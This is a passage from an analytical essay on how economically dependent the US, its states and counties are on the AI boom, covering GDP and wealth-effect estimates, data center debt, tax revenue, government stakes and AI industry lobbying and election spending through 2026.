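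Furman then adds the rise in AI companies' shares, which he treats as a result of investors expecting higher profits. This doubles the combined effect to about 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 percentage point of unemployment. The Fed's interest rate is about 0.35 percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been, according to Furman's companion page, *What If?*.

These figures are effects on the size of the economy, while the other estimates are of its growth. A 0.6% effect built up over a little more than two years adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. If the economy grows around 2% a year, AI would account for about an eighth of that growth. The buildout without the boom in share prices would account for about half of AI's contribution.

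If data center spending fell back to trend and the share gains disappeared, the effects in the model would roughly reverse, but faster than they built up. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower in the year after. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession."

Dependence would increase if the boom continued. If spending stayed at 1.6% of GDP, the buildout alone would raise GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending kept growing by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect would be about 0.7%.

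Furman is careful to call this one model and not the definitive truth. FRB/US tends to produce small responses, partly because its authors estimated it on calm periods, and he lists the financial system and supply chains among the things it handles badly. A crash that froze lending would do more damage than the model can show. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gain from AI, which Furman thinks is still small. On the other hand, trade data suggest that the import share may be above 75%, in which case the buildout has mattered even less. (Furman also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran the simulations under his direction.)

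The main disagreement between economists may be about why other investment is weak. Private investment outside computers, communication equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction other than data centers and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22%. If AI crowded out this investment by raising interest rates and competing for builders, some of it would return once AI spending fell. Yglesias expects a modest loss for this reason. If the weakness has another cause, such as uncertainty about tariffs, which Bivens blames in part, then AI spending has been supporting the economy and little would replace it. Furman's model includes the effect of interest rates, but it can't establish how much investment would actually return.

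### The wealth effect

The wealth effect is the change in household spending caused by a change in the value of what households own. Economists usually write it as

change in yearly spending = *m* × change in wealth

where *m* is the amount by which a household raises its yearly spending for each extra dollar of wealth. Bivens takes the standard estimate for shares, about 2 cents. Bigot and Espic, two economists whose 2026 study for the Bank of France Chinn cites, use 2.7 cents. With that number they attribute about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising share prices.

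Consumption is a little over two-thirds of GDP, so this would be about 0.7 point of GDP growth, much more than any net estimate for data centers. But Bigot and Espic count all shares, not only those of AI companies. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. Two-fifths of 0.7 point is just under 0.3 point, before any response by the Fed. This estimate is very rough, because the seven also have older businesses and hopes for AI have raised other companies' share prices too.

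Bivens works through a large loss. He supposes that share prices fall from 40 times companies' yearly earnings to 30 times, which is still slightly above the average for 1989 to 2019. Households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they lose about $10 trillion:

- At 2 cents per dollar, spending falls by $200 billion a year, or 0.65% of GDP.
- At 2.7 cents per dollar, it falls by $270 billion, or almost 0.9% of GDP.

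The loss to GDP would be somewhat smaller, because some of the spending households cut would have gone to foreign goods, and the Fed could lower interest rates. It would also take time, since people don't adjust their spending as soon as the market falls.

Relative to the economy, a loss of this size is about half the fall in household wealth when the housing bubble burst in 2006–2009. Much of that loss was in housing, and Bivens estimates that housing wealth affects spending two or three times as much as share wealth does. The crash of 2000–2002 is a closer comparison. American share prices fell by almost half, and the country had a mild recession, but GDP still grew by about 1% in 2001. Unemployment kept rising until 2003, which voters would have noticed more than the GDP figures.

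Bivens is more worried than Furman. He estimates that the wealth effect and the extra AI investment, both rounded up, total nearly 1% of GDP, and he thinks losing both quickly could be almost enough to push the economy into recession. By June 2026, in EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, he put their combined contribution at over a percentage point of growth. His figures don't include the Fed's response, and he assumed a much lower import share than Furman, perhaps a third or more of equipment. Bivens and Furman both consider the stock boom more important and more fragile than the buildout.

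### Who owns the shares

The Fed's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of American families owned shares, including those held in funds and retirement accounts. But the richest 10% of households hold close to 90% of the value of shares and mutual funds outside pensions. If a $10 trillion loss were split the same way, the other 90% of households would lose about $1 trillion in total, or a little over $8,000 each on average, and many would lose nothing.

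This weakens the political side of premise 1. Most voters would not lose enough in the market to change how they live. They would suffer mainly if they lost work because richer people cut their spending. But the people who would lose most in the market are also the most likely to donate to politicians and to get their calls returned.

Retirement plans also expose workers and employers to AI stocks. Workers with retirement accounts often hold index funds, which buy shares in proportion to each company's value, so their AI holdings grew automatically as AI companies became more valuable. Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, says in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) that the big cloud companies have come to dominate the indices. Workers with a traditional pension are promised a fixed income, so if the fund loses money, the employer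 has to make up the difference. For teachers and police officers, the employer is a state or city government.

Pension funds also lend to the builders, often indirectly. A fund may own shares in Microsoft, a stake in an infrastructure fund that owns data centers, and part of a private-credit fund (an investment fund that makes loans, as a bank would) that lends against chips. On paper these are different kinds of investment, but all of them lose value if demand for AI computing falls. Stefan Hepp, an adjunct professor at the University of Chicago, makes this point in Chicago Booth Review's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

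*Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, proposes measures to keep pension funds out of speculative data center securities, possibly by making them sell what they hold. The stated purpose is to protect savers, but such a rule would also make later measures to slow AI easier to pass, because fewer retirees would lose money from them.

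### How debt could make a fall worse

Until recently, the big technology companies paid for data centers mostly out of their profits. In the September draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School projects that investment in American AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Railroad investment averaged about 2.4% of GDP between 1865 and 1890. His projection is based on the projects in the pipeline, at an estimated cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt of capacity.

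The projection is uncertain. His March draft gave figures of $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP, and developers may not build everything they have announced. The research firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital spending by the five largest companies in the AI buildout to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Early in the year, Bivens was reassured that companies were paying for most of the buildout out of profits, unlike in earlier bubbles, but that reassurance is becoming outdated.

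Meta's Hyperion data center, which costs about $30 billion, is an example of this borrowing. Meta sold 80% of its ownership to Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Debt therefore covers about 90% of the project's value, whereas Meta's own debt was about 25% of its book value at the end of 2025. Meta will rent the data center on four-year leases from 2029 and can leave at the end of each one. If it leaves and the property then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. Under American accounting rules, neither the future leases nor this guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet yet.

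Debt of this kind could make a fall worse. If demand for AI computing disappoints and tenants give up their leases, many owners could try to sell chips and buildings at once, pushing prices down. Lenders would then find that their collateral is worth less than the loan and refuse to refinance other projects, including sound ones. Guarantees may fail at the same time. In June 2026 Apollo and another investment firm, Blackstone, set up a company to borrow $35 billion for chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which makes those chips, promised to cover any shortfall if they have to be sold, but a slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably hurt Broadcom too.

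Hepp's stress test suggests that credit losses would still be much smaller than losses on shares. In a severe case, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, and lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion. Private-credit funds take the first losses and pass them on mainly to pension plans and endowments. Banks have safer positions, so Hepp does not expect a repeat of 2008. Since these loans rarely trade, the losses might appear gradually, as delayed projects and failed refinancings. In a paper for the European Central Bank, Slok (2026) argues more optimistically that money from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds is more stable than the shares and short-term bank loans that financed the 1990s technology boom.

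Finance experts surveyed by the University of Chicago's Clark Center in October 2026 disagreed about the risks of chip suppliers lending to their own customers. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks this lending makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT thinks it keeps the risk inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

Slow losses would be less likely than sudden ones to cause a panic that forced a government to drop its policy of slowing AI. But they could continue into an election campaign, with public pension funds reporting new losses every few months.

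### What different brakes would cost

A halt on new data centers would mainly reduce construction and equipment purchases. Much of the cost would fall on Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment. In Furman's model, removing the whole buildout would lower US GDP by about 0.3%. The fall would be gradual if companies could finish projects already under way, as Stephen Brown of Capital Economics expects in an ordinary pullback. Some builders and electricians would find other work, but they might have to move for it.

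A halt to data center construction might benefit some AI investors. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that existing data centers could become more valuable if shortages of power or chips prevented new construction, because they would face less competition. A legal limit on construction should have the same effect. Chip sellers and companies counting on capacity they have not yet built would lose the most.

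A limit on training would have less direct effect on construction, since companies would still need computers to run existing models. Its main cost would come from a fall in share prices, the size of which would depend on how much of those prices reflects hope for better models. If a limit cut the value of household shares by 10%, households would lose $4 trillion. At 2 to 2.7 cents per dollar of lost wealth, their spending would fall by $80 billion to $108 billion, or roughly 0.3% of GDP. The limit would also reduce the value of data centers built specifically for training. Many of these are in remote areas where power is cheap, so they are less suited to services that need to answer users immediately.

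A general loss of investor confidence would reduce growth most, because it would affect construction, share prices and credit together. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics estimates that an AI pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. Furman estimates half a point in the first year, and Bivens estimates about a point if all three fall at once. In the worst case, the loss of wealth alone could have a larger effect. If shares fell by $14 trillion, the high end of Hepp's range, and households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by about 1.2% of GDP.

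Moderate restrictions on AI could set off this kind of collapse if investors took them as a sign of stricter measures to come. Restrictions with clear and credible limits should therefore do less economic damage. In July 2026 American lawmakers proposed giving the government power to shut down the most powerful models. Hepp lists this proposal and the release of a strong free Chinese model that month among events that could weaken expected demand for paid AI.

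None of these figures includes the future growth that a country might give up by slowing AI. That loss is small so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had only small effects on productivity and jobs, and that most companies use it little or not at all. Wachter and Wachter try to infer future growth from what companies are investing, assuming that they are not overbuilding. They calculate that for the spending to pay for itself, AI would have to add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether further breakthroughs arrive. If the upper half of that range is right, a long halt on AI training would eventually cost far more than a market crash.

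### Why officials may still believe the larger figures

The best available evidence supports a weak version of premise 1. If AI investment fell sharply, US growth would probably be 0.25 to 1 percentage point lower over the following year. A recession is possible but less likely. The loss would matter, but Sacks's comparison with halting the economy exaggerates it several times over.

Officials are still likely to hear the gross figures more often, because anyone can calculate one from the quarterly GDP release, while a counterfactual needs a model and a list of assumptions. Furman's 2025 calculation that growth would have been 0.1% without technology investment attracted wide attention. He published it with a caveat that is harder to fit in a headline. AI Data Analytics Network's *Data center investment drives US economy growth* noted his view that growth would probably have been higher than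 0.1% if the AI buildout had not happened.

An official who accepted Furman's estimate might still hesitate to slow AI down. The half-point loss is a central estimate from a model that handles financial crises badly, and a politician who expects to lose office if there is a recession may care more about a 10% chance of a severe one than about the central estimate. The Fed could cut interest rates to reduce the damage, but cuts take a year or more to have their full effect, and a president can't be sure of getting them.

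AI shares can fall for many reasons, as they did in November 2026, when there was no national limit on AI. If they fell in the months after such a limit took effect, its opponents would blame it for the whole loss, and voters couldn't easily check whether that was true.

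## Tax revenue and public ownership

A fall in AI shares could damage public budgets even if it didn't cause a recession. *Revenue Estimates* (2026), published in May by California's finance department, estimated that a stock market fall of more than 20% that lasted through the end of the year could leave state revenue $15 billion to $20 billion below forecast, even without a recession. Other governments gain much less from AI, and some give up revenue to attract it, so premise 1 can be true for one government but not for its neighbor.

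### How the money arrives

AI companies, their staff and their shareholders pay several taxes, which go to different governments:

| Source of revenue | Who collects it in the US | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax on staff shares | Federal government and most states | Lower share prices, or layoffs |
| Tax on capital gains | Federal government and most states | Lower share prices, or owners who don't sell |
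| Corporate income tax | Federal government and most states | Lower profits, or larger deductions for new equipment |
| Property tax on data centers | Counties, cities and school districts | Fewer new buildings and servers |
| Sales tax on equipment | States and some local governments, unless they exempt it | Fewer purchases |
| Payments on chip exports | Federal government | Fewer foreign sales |

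Corporate tax raises less during a building boom than companies' profits would suggest. Since 2025, federal law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that buys $10 billion of servers can cut its taxable profit by $10 billion, which lowers its tax by $2.1 billion at the 21% federal rate. If a policy to slow AI stopped those purchases and profits did not fall, federal corporate tax receipts would rise for a while.

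### California and the stock market

California gets most of its tax revenue from AI through income tax. Technology companies often pay their staff partly in shares, which the state taxes as wages, based on their price on the day the worker takes full ownership. The employer usually withholds the tax by selling some of the shares and sending the proceeds to the tax authorities. In December 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimated that stock pay at California technology companies supplied about 10% of the state's income tax withholding, or roughly $10 billion a year.

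Capital gains bring in more revenue, but less reliably. If an investor buys a share for $100 and sells it for $200, California taxes the $100 gain. If the price falls by a quarter, to $150, before she sells, the taxable gain falls by half. The State of California estimates that Californians reported $287 billion of gains in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. At a tax rate of around 10%, that would yield about $29 billion, or nearly a fifth of the state's income tax revenue. Some of these gains came from houses and from companies that have little to do with AI.

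These two routes may not account for the whole effect. In late 2022, when share prices were low, withholding fell by nearly $3 billion from a year earlier, although jobs and wages were flat. Stock pay at the largest technology companies explained only a small part of the drop. The Legislative Analyst's Office suspects that other kinds of pay also rise and fall with the stock market, in ways its data can't show.

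Stock market launches, by contrast, have brought in less than the publicity suggested. Sisney (2026), in *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*, reports a Legislative Analyst's Office estimate that Anthropic's launch added about $1 billion to withholding in November 2026. That is less than 1% of a year's income tax. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, had given reasons to expect a modest sum: some companies' staff shares become taxable before the launch, many workers have already sold shares privately, and rich shareholders can borrow against their shares instead of selling them.

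California has already committed much of its windfall. By November 2025, AI stocks had raised tax collections by about $11 billion, but nearly all of it was absorbed by the school spending and reserve deposits that the state constitution requires when revenue rises (Bloomberg Government, *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion*, 2025). By May 2026, expected revenue was $25 billion above the governor's January projection (CalTax, 2026). The June budget then relied on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health services, especially for undocumented immigrants (Yu, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, 2026).

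Most households own too few shares to lose much in a crash, but many use schools and clinics that depend on shareholders' taxes. A teacher with no AI shares could lose her job because Nvidia's share price fell. This strengthens the political side of premise 1.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) can be used to estimate the dependence. Its main forecast is a $2 billion deficit at the end of the 2027–28 fiscal year. According to Yu, the deficit would grow to $15 billion a year by 2028–29, or to $35 billion if the stock market crashed in 2027. A crash would therefore add about $20 billion a year to the deficit, or about 8% of the state's general spending. The dependence is probably larger than this, because the analysts had already lowered their main forecast to allow for a possible downturn. In May they had warned in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) that a repeat of the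 dot-com bust could cause a $100 billion revenue shortfall.

So far, this dependence has not stopped California from regulating or taxing technology companies. In 2025 the state passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, although Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. In June 2026 it extended its sales tax to downloaded software, which should raise $900 million a year (Stan, 2026, *California will tax downloaded software for the first time*). Neither measure was likely to move share prices much. A limit on AI training would be a harder test, since a 10% fall in the market might cost the state several billion dollars.

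### Loudoun County and the value of servers

Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that the industry supplied about 31% of the county's revenue. Data centers make up 71% of the business property that Loudoun taxes, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reported that their land and buildings alone were worth $41 billion in 2025, up $16 billion in a year.

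Loudoun County also taxes the equipment inside data centers, at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, and computers lose value quickly. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers, and the county values them at half their cost in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after that. The company pays about $21 million in the first year but only about $4 million in the fifth. Unless the company replaces its servers, the county loses four-fifths of the revenue even if no data center closes. Loudoun could therefore withstand a halt on new buildings much better than a limit on buying chips.

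Residents benefit through lower taxes and more spending. For 2026 Loudoun cut its tax rate on cars and kept its equipment rate unchanged, Blue Ridge Leader reported, and the new budget added 234 staff positions and $105 million for schools. In 2023 officials set up a fund in case the revenue fell, and a further $47.7 million was due to bring it to its full size, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025).

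Officials who depend on data centers sometimes restrict them or raise their taxes. In March 2025 Loudoun's supervisors ended a rule that had let developers build data centers in some areas without the board's approval. Neighboring Prince William County raised its equipment tax rate from $3.70 to $4.15 and expected to collect another $18 million, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). A year later it raised the rate to $4.50 and cut the rate on homes. The supervisor who proposed the second increase wrote in Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* that it shifted "more of the tax burden off of residents and onto data centers."

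Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the idea that investments become easier to tax once they are built, helps explain the tax increases. But when an increase pays for lower taxes on homes, it also gives homeowners more to lose if the industry shrinks.

### Texas and the cost of exemptions

Texas has no personal income tax, so it collects nothing when an engineer in Austin receives shares. To attract data centers, it also exempts their equipment from state sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a calculation by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, that the exemption's cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. At the state's 6.25% rate, that would correspond to about $53 billion of untaxed purchases.

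Ending the exemption would not bring in the full $3.3 billion. If half of the purchases moved to other states, Texas would collect only half of that amount, and counties and school districts would lose property tax from the data centers that went elsewhere. But a state legislator looking for money can still see the exemption as a cost, and dependence on AI revenue gives her little reason to defend it.

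The exemption also gives opponents of data centers an argument that is easy to explain. Ruddock quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, who said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers." James Talarico called for ending the exemption and won a US Senate seat in November 2026, though US senators do not vote on Texas state taxes.

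### The governments that gain and the governments that could act

The governments that depend most on AI revenue are the least able to restrict the most powerful models. Loudoun County's supervisors can refuse a data center but can't limit a training run in another state. Congress could limit training nationwide, and it has less reason to worry about the revenue. The federal government also taxes gains on shares, but it can borrow when receipts fall, whereas nearly every state has to balance its budget.

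California is a partial exception, since many of the leading AI companies are based there and it can regulate them directly. But a safety rule that prevented a disaster would protect people everywhere, while California alone would lose the tax revenue. That gives the state a reason to leave the most expensive rules to the federal government.

Members of Congress also represent the places that would lose money. California has 52 of the 435 House seats, and its governor could ask those members to oppose a national limit that threatened the state's health budget. Congress could weaken this objection by compensating the states that lost most, which would cost little relative to the federal budget.

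A new data center tax in Virginia has spread dependence on the industry from counties to the state. Data centers in Loudoun and Prince William will pay most of the tax, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*, but most of the money goes to the state's general fund. Some will help close transit deficits in Arlington and Alexandria and a school budget gap in Fairfax County. The tax addresses complaints that the industry pays too little, but it also gives legislators from places with few data centers a reason to want the industry to stay.

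Local voters and officials may also want different things from their state government than from their county. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* backed ending Virginia's sales tax exemption, even though the exemption helps attract data centers that benefit Loudoun's own budget.

### Public stakes and export payments

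A government that owns part of a company has another reason to care about the company's value. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion by converting grants it had already promised into shares. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions.

The same month, the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a rule to carry out the deal. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but in January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country. This let the government collect its share when those chips passed through the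 US on their way to China.

These payments create little dependence. If companies sold $20 billion of such chips in a year, the government would collect $5 billion, or about 0.1% of its revenue. But the payments give officials a reason to loosen export controls, which slow AI development in China.

Trump was still only considering government stakes in AI developers as of 1 November 2026, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

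Owning a stake in an AI company would make it more expensive for the government to slow AI development. If the government owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a limit on training cut the company's value by a fifth, the stake would lose $20 billion in value. Officials who had defended the purchase would also look foolish. States that receive tobacco settlement money have a similar conflict of interest, because their payments shrink when cigarette sales fall.

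However, the government already has a large interest in companies' profits through the corporate tax, which takes 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. A 10% stake would entitle it to a tenth of the remaining 79 cents, or about 8 cents more. The stake might still influence officials more than the tax does, because anyone can look up the stake's value on any day.

But public ownership could help a government restrain a company, because owners can appoint directors, demand information and vote against dangerous projects. The government's stake in Intel gave it a financial interest but very little of this control. In June 2025 it had made nearly the opposite arrangement with US Steel, receiving a "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as closing certain plants but gives it no part of the profits. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials block a training run without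 the treasury losing money on an investment.

But officials with control over an AI company may not use it to slow AI down. A government that wants better weapons or faster growth could push the company to take more risks, and a president could use the veto to reward allies. Kyrylenko objects to government stakes because they would concentrate power in Washington.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens' work

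The officials discussed so far need both AI revenue and voters. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, considers what would happen if states needed their citizens much less.

States have relied on people to pay taxes, keep the economy going and serve in the army. This gave even undemocratic rulers a reason to educate their people and grant them some rights. If AI did most of the work, its profits could fund the state, and workers' taxes would no longer cover the cost of educating them. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring voters or taking away their freedoms.

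This would affect premise 4 as well as premise 1. Lobbying competes with officials' incentive to respond to public hostility, whereas the change Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken that incentive. Hostility could then keep growing without making brakes more likely.

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani applied the term "rentier state" to the oil-funded governments of the Arab world in a 1987 book. Such a government gets a large share of its revenue from selling oil abroad (about 40% or more, by Luciani's threshold) and taxes its own people lightly. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money, and the government can use the oil revenue to keep powerful families and the army loyal.

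The evidence for this theory is mixed. Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods, in many cases starting before they had oil. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. If they are right, many oil states would probably have been undemocratic without oil.

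The comparison with AI is also imperfect because oil states usually own their oil, while private companies own most AI. A government would have to tax the companies' profits and keep them willing to invest, so it would depend less on its citizens and more on the companies. Public ownership would make it more like an oil state, giving it more power over the industry and perhaps making it depend even less on its citizens.

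The main objection is that a state with sound institutions can take money from an industry and still control it. When Norway discovered its large oil fields in 1969, it had a long-established democracy and a capable civil service. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, saves the proceeds in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. It remains a democracy and still taxes wages heavily.

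*Gradual Disempowerment* responds to a version of this objection, that the state, the economy and the culture will keep one another in check. It argues that each can also make the others worse, as when companies use their profits to lobby against the public interest, and that all three have the same incentives to replace people with AI. Norway's history shows that a large source of outside revenue need not ruin a democracy. But Norway still needed people to work as judges, soldiers and tax inspectors, so its history can't show what would happen if a government stopped needing people for most other purposes as well as for revenue.

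Governments today are still far from that situation. Stock pay at technology companies supplies less than 7% of California's income tax, and in November 2026 the state's voters made its higher tax rates on top earners permanent. Loudoun's 31% is closer to Luciani's threshold, but residents still elect the county's supervisors and do most of its work.

Norway's saving rule may be more useful in the near term than its other institutions, because a government that doesn't spend a windfall can afford to lose it. California did the opposite during the boom. Its May 2026 budget plan relied on about $20 billion in withdrawals from its main reserve and skipped deposits, and the Legislative Analyst's Office urged it to put $20 billion back. Slowing AI down would still cost the state revenue, but a larger reserve would give it a few years to adjust before it had to cut services.

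## Lobbying and campaign money that grow with the industry

Premise 3 is that the AI industry's resources for instrumental power, such as lobbying and campaign donations, grow with the industry. AI companies and their investors do spend far more on politics than they did in 2023. But their money achieved little in the 2026 elections, and in November companies were still asking Congress to override state AI laws.

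### Why a few companies can out-organize the public

Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and spare 330 million Americans harm worth $60 each. The public would gain almost $20 billion, about twice what the companies would lose. But each company has good reason to spend $20 million fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up a weekend to campaign for a $60 benefit, especially since they would get it anyway if enough other people campaigned.

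Olson added that in a small group, one or two members may care enough to pay for nearly everything. Leading the Future, the largest network of pro-industry campaign committees, is an example. Its committees raised $80.8 million for the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. About 93% of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

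In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy from politicians with votes and money. He tested this partly with the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads had less to fear from truck competition. Stigler thought industries often want regulation because it can keep out new competitors. A rich AI developer might likewise support a licensing rule that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, so AI companies' political power could produce some AI laws as well as prevent others.

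In "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm" (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales described a loop between market power and political power, which he named after the Medici, the bankers who ruled Florence. A company with market power can charge more than it could under competition. According to Akimitsu's summary of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this gives the company both the means and the motive to seek political power. It can then use its political power to keep rivals out, protecting the profits that pay for more lobbying. Zingales thought the loop's strength depended partly on campaign finance laws, the courts and the press.

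Zingales's loop depends on market power, which an industry can lack even when its revenue is growing quickly. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of every company in a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 10 × 10² = 1,000. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu puts the use of leading AI models at about 1,150 and the advanced packaging of AI chips at 8,100. On these figures, the loop fits some chip suppliers better than AI developers, though many of those suppliers are foreign and have less influence in Washington.

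### Does political spending keep pace with revenue?

Premise 3 needs an assumption that neither Olson nor Zingales supplies. A simple way to write it is

influence = revenue × share of revenue spent on politics × influence gained per dollar

If AI companies keep spending the same share of their revenue on politics, their influence will probably grow more slowly than their revenue. Each extra dollar is likely to achieve less than the last, because a voter who has seen an advertisement ten times learns little from the eleventh, and opponents may raise more money in response. For influence to double when revenue doubles, companies would probably have to spend a larger share.

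Olson's argument also gets weaker as AI grows. Few people would campaign over a $60 harm, but many would over a $6,000 one, such as losing part of a year's pay.

Federal disclosures show that AI companies don't spend a constant share of their revenue on lobbying. OpenAI's reported lobbying spending rose about 70%, from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, while its revenue rose about 250%, from $3.7 billion to roughly $13 billion. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $720,000 to just over $3 million. Nvidia's rose more than sevenfold, from $640,000 to nearly $5 million, while its revenue grew by about two-thirds. The change for Nvidia was that the government was deciding which chips it could sell to China. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, far more than the other three combined, but it also lobbies on many matters besides AI.

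*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI campaign committees spent $79 million on House and Senate races in the 2026 elections. That is about 0.01% of the $755 billion in capital spending that the five biggest cloud companies expected that year. The industry could have spent a hundred times as much on politics if its leaders had thought it would work. The main limit on its political spending is what money can achieve, and more revenue does little to change that.

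### Who raised the money

Most of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network has one committee for each party and wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. By Citation Needed's count, it spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races. The fundraising totals it announces are larger than those in its committees' filings because they include affiliated nonprofits, which can keep their donors secret. In April 2026 it said the whole network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

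The main network on the other side, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that the network's super PACs had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by late October. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind them, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Half of that could have come from Anthropic, since Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, lists two donations from the company totaling $40 million. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections, but a nonprofit that covers other expenses with such a gift has more left for campaigns.

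Meta has concentrated on state politics, where legislators were writing most of the AI laws. It put $45 million into one committee and $20 million into another, and both were still inactive in June 2026. Its other committees had spent $1.9 million on state races in Texas and Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave more than $180 million to campaign committees and related nonprofits before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, includes donations to opposing sides in this total.

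### How their candidates did

Both networks did well in the primaries. By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First's candidates had won everywhere except in New York's 12th District, the most expensive AI contest of the year.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against candidate Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Committees that favor regulation spent at least $13 million supporting him by Citation Needed's count, or $19 million according to Fortune (2026), which included more groups. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, which Leading the Future could count as a win, but Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on building data centers. After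 winning, he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future targeted him, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin has an interest in saying so, but in November 2025, seven months before the vote, Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* had already described the attention as a boost to the campaign.

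Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina, its largest bet in a competitive general election. Roughly half of the money went through a committee created to support candidates who favor data centers. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

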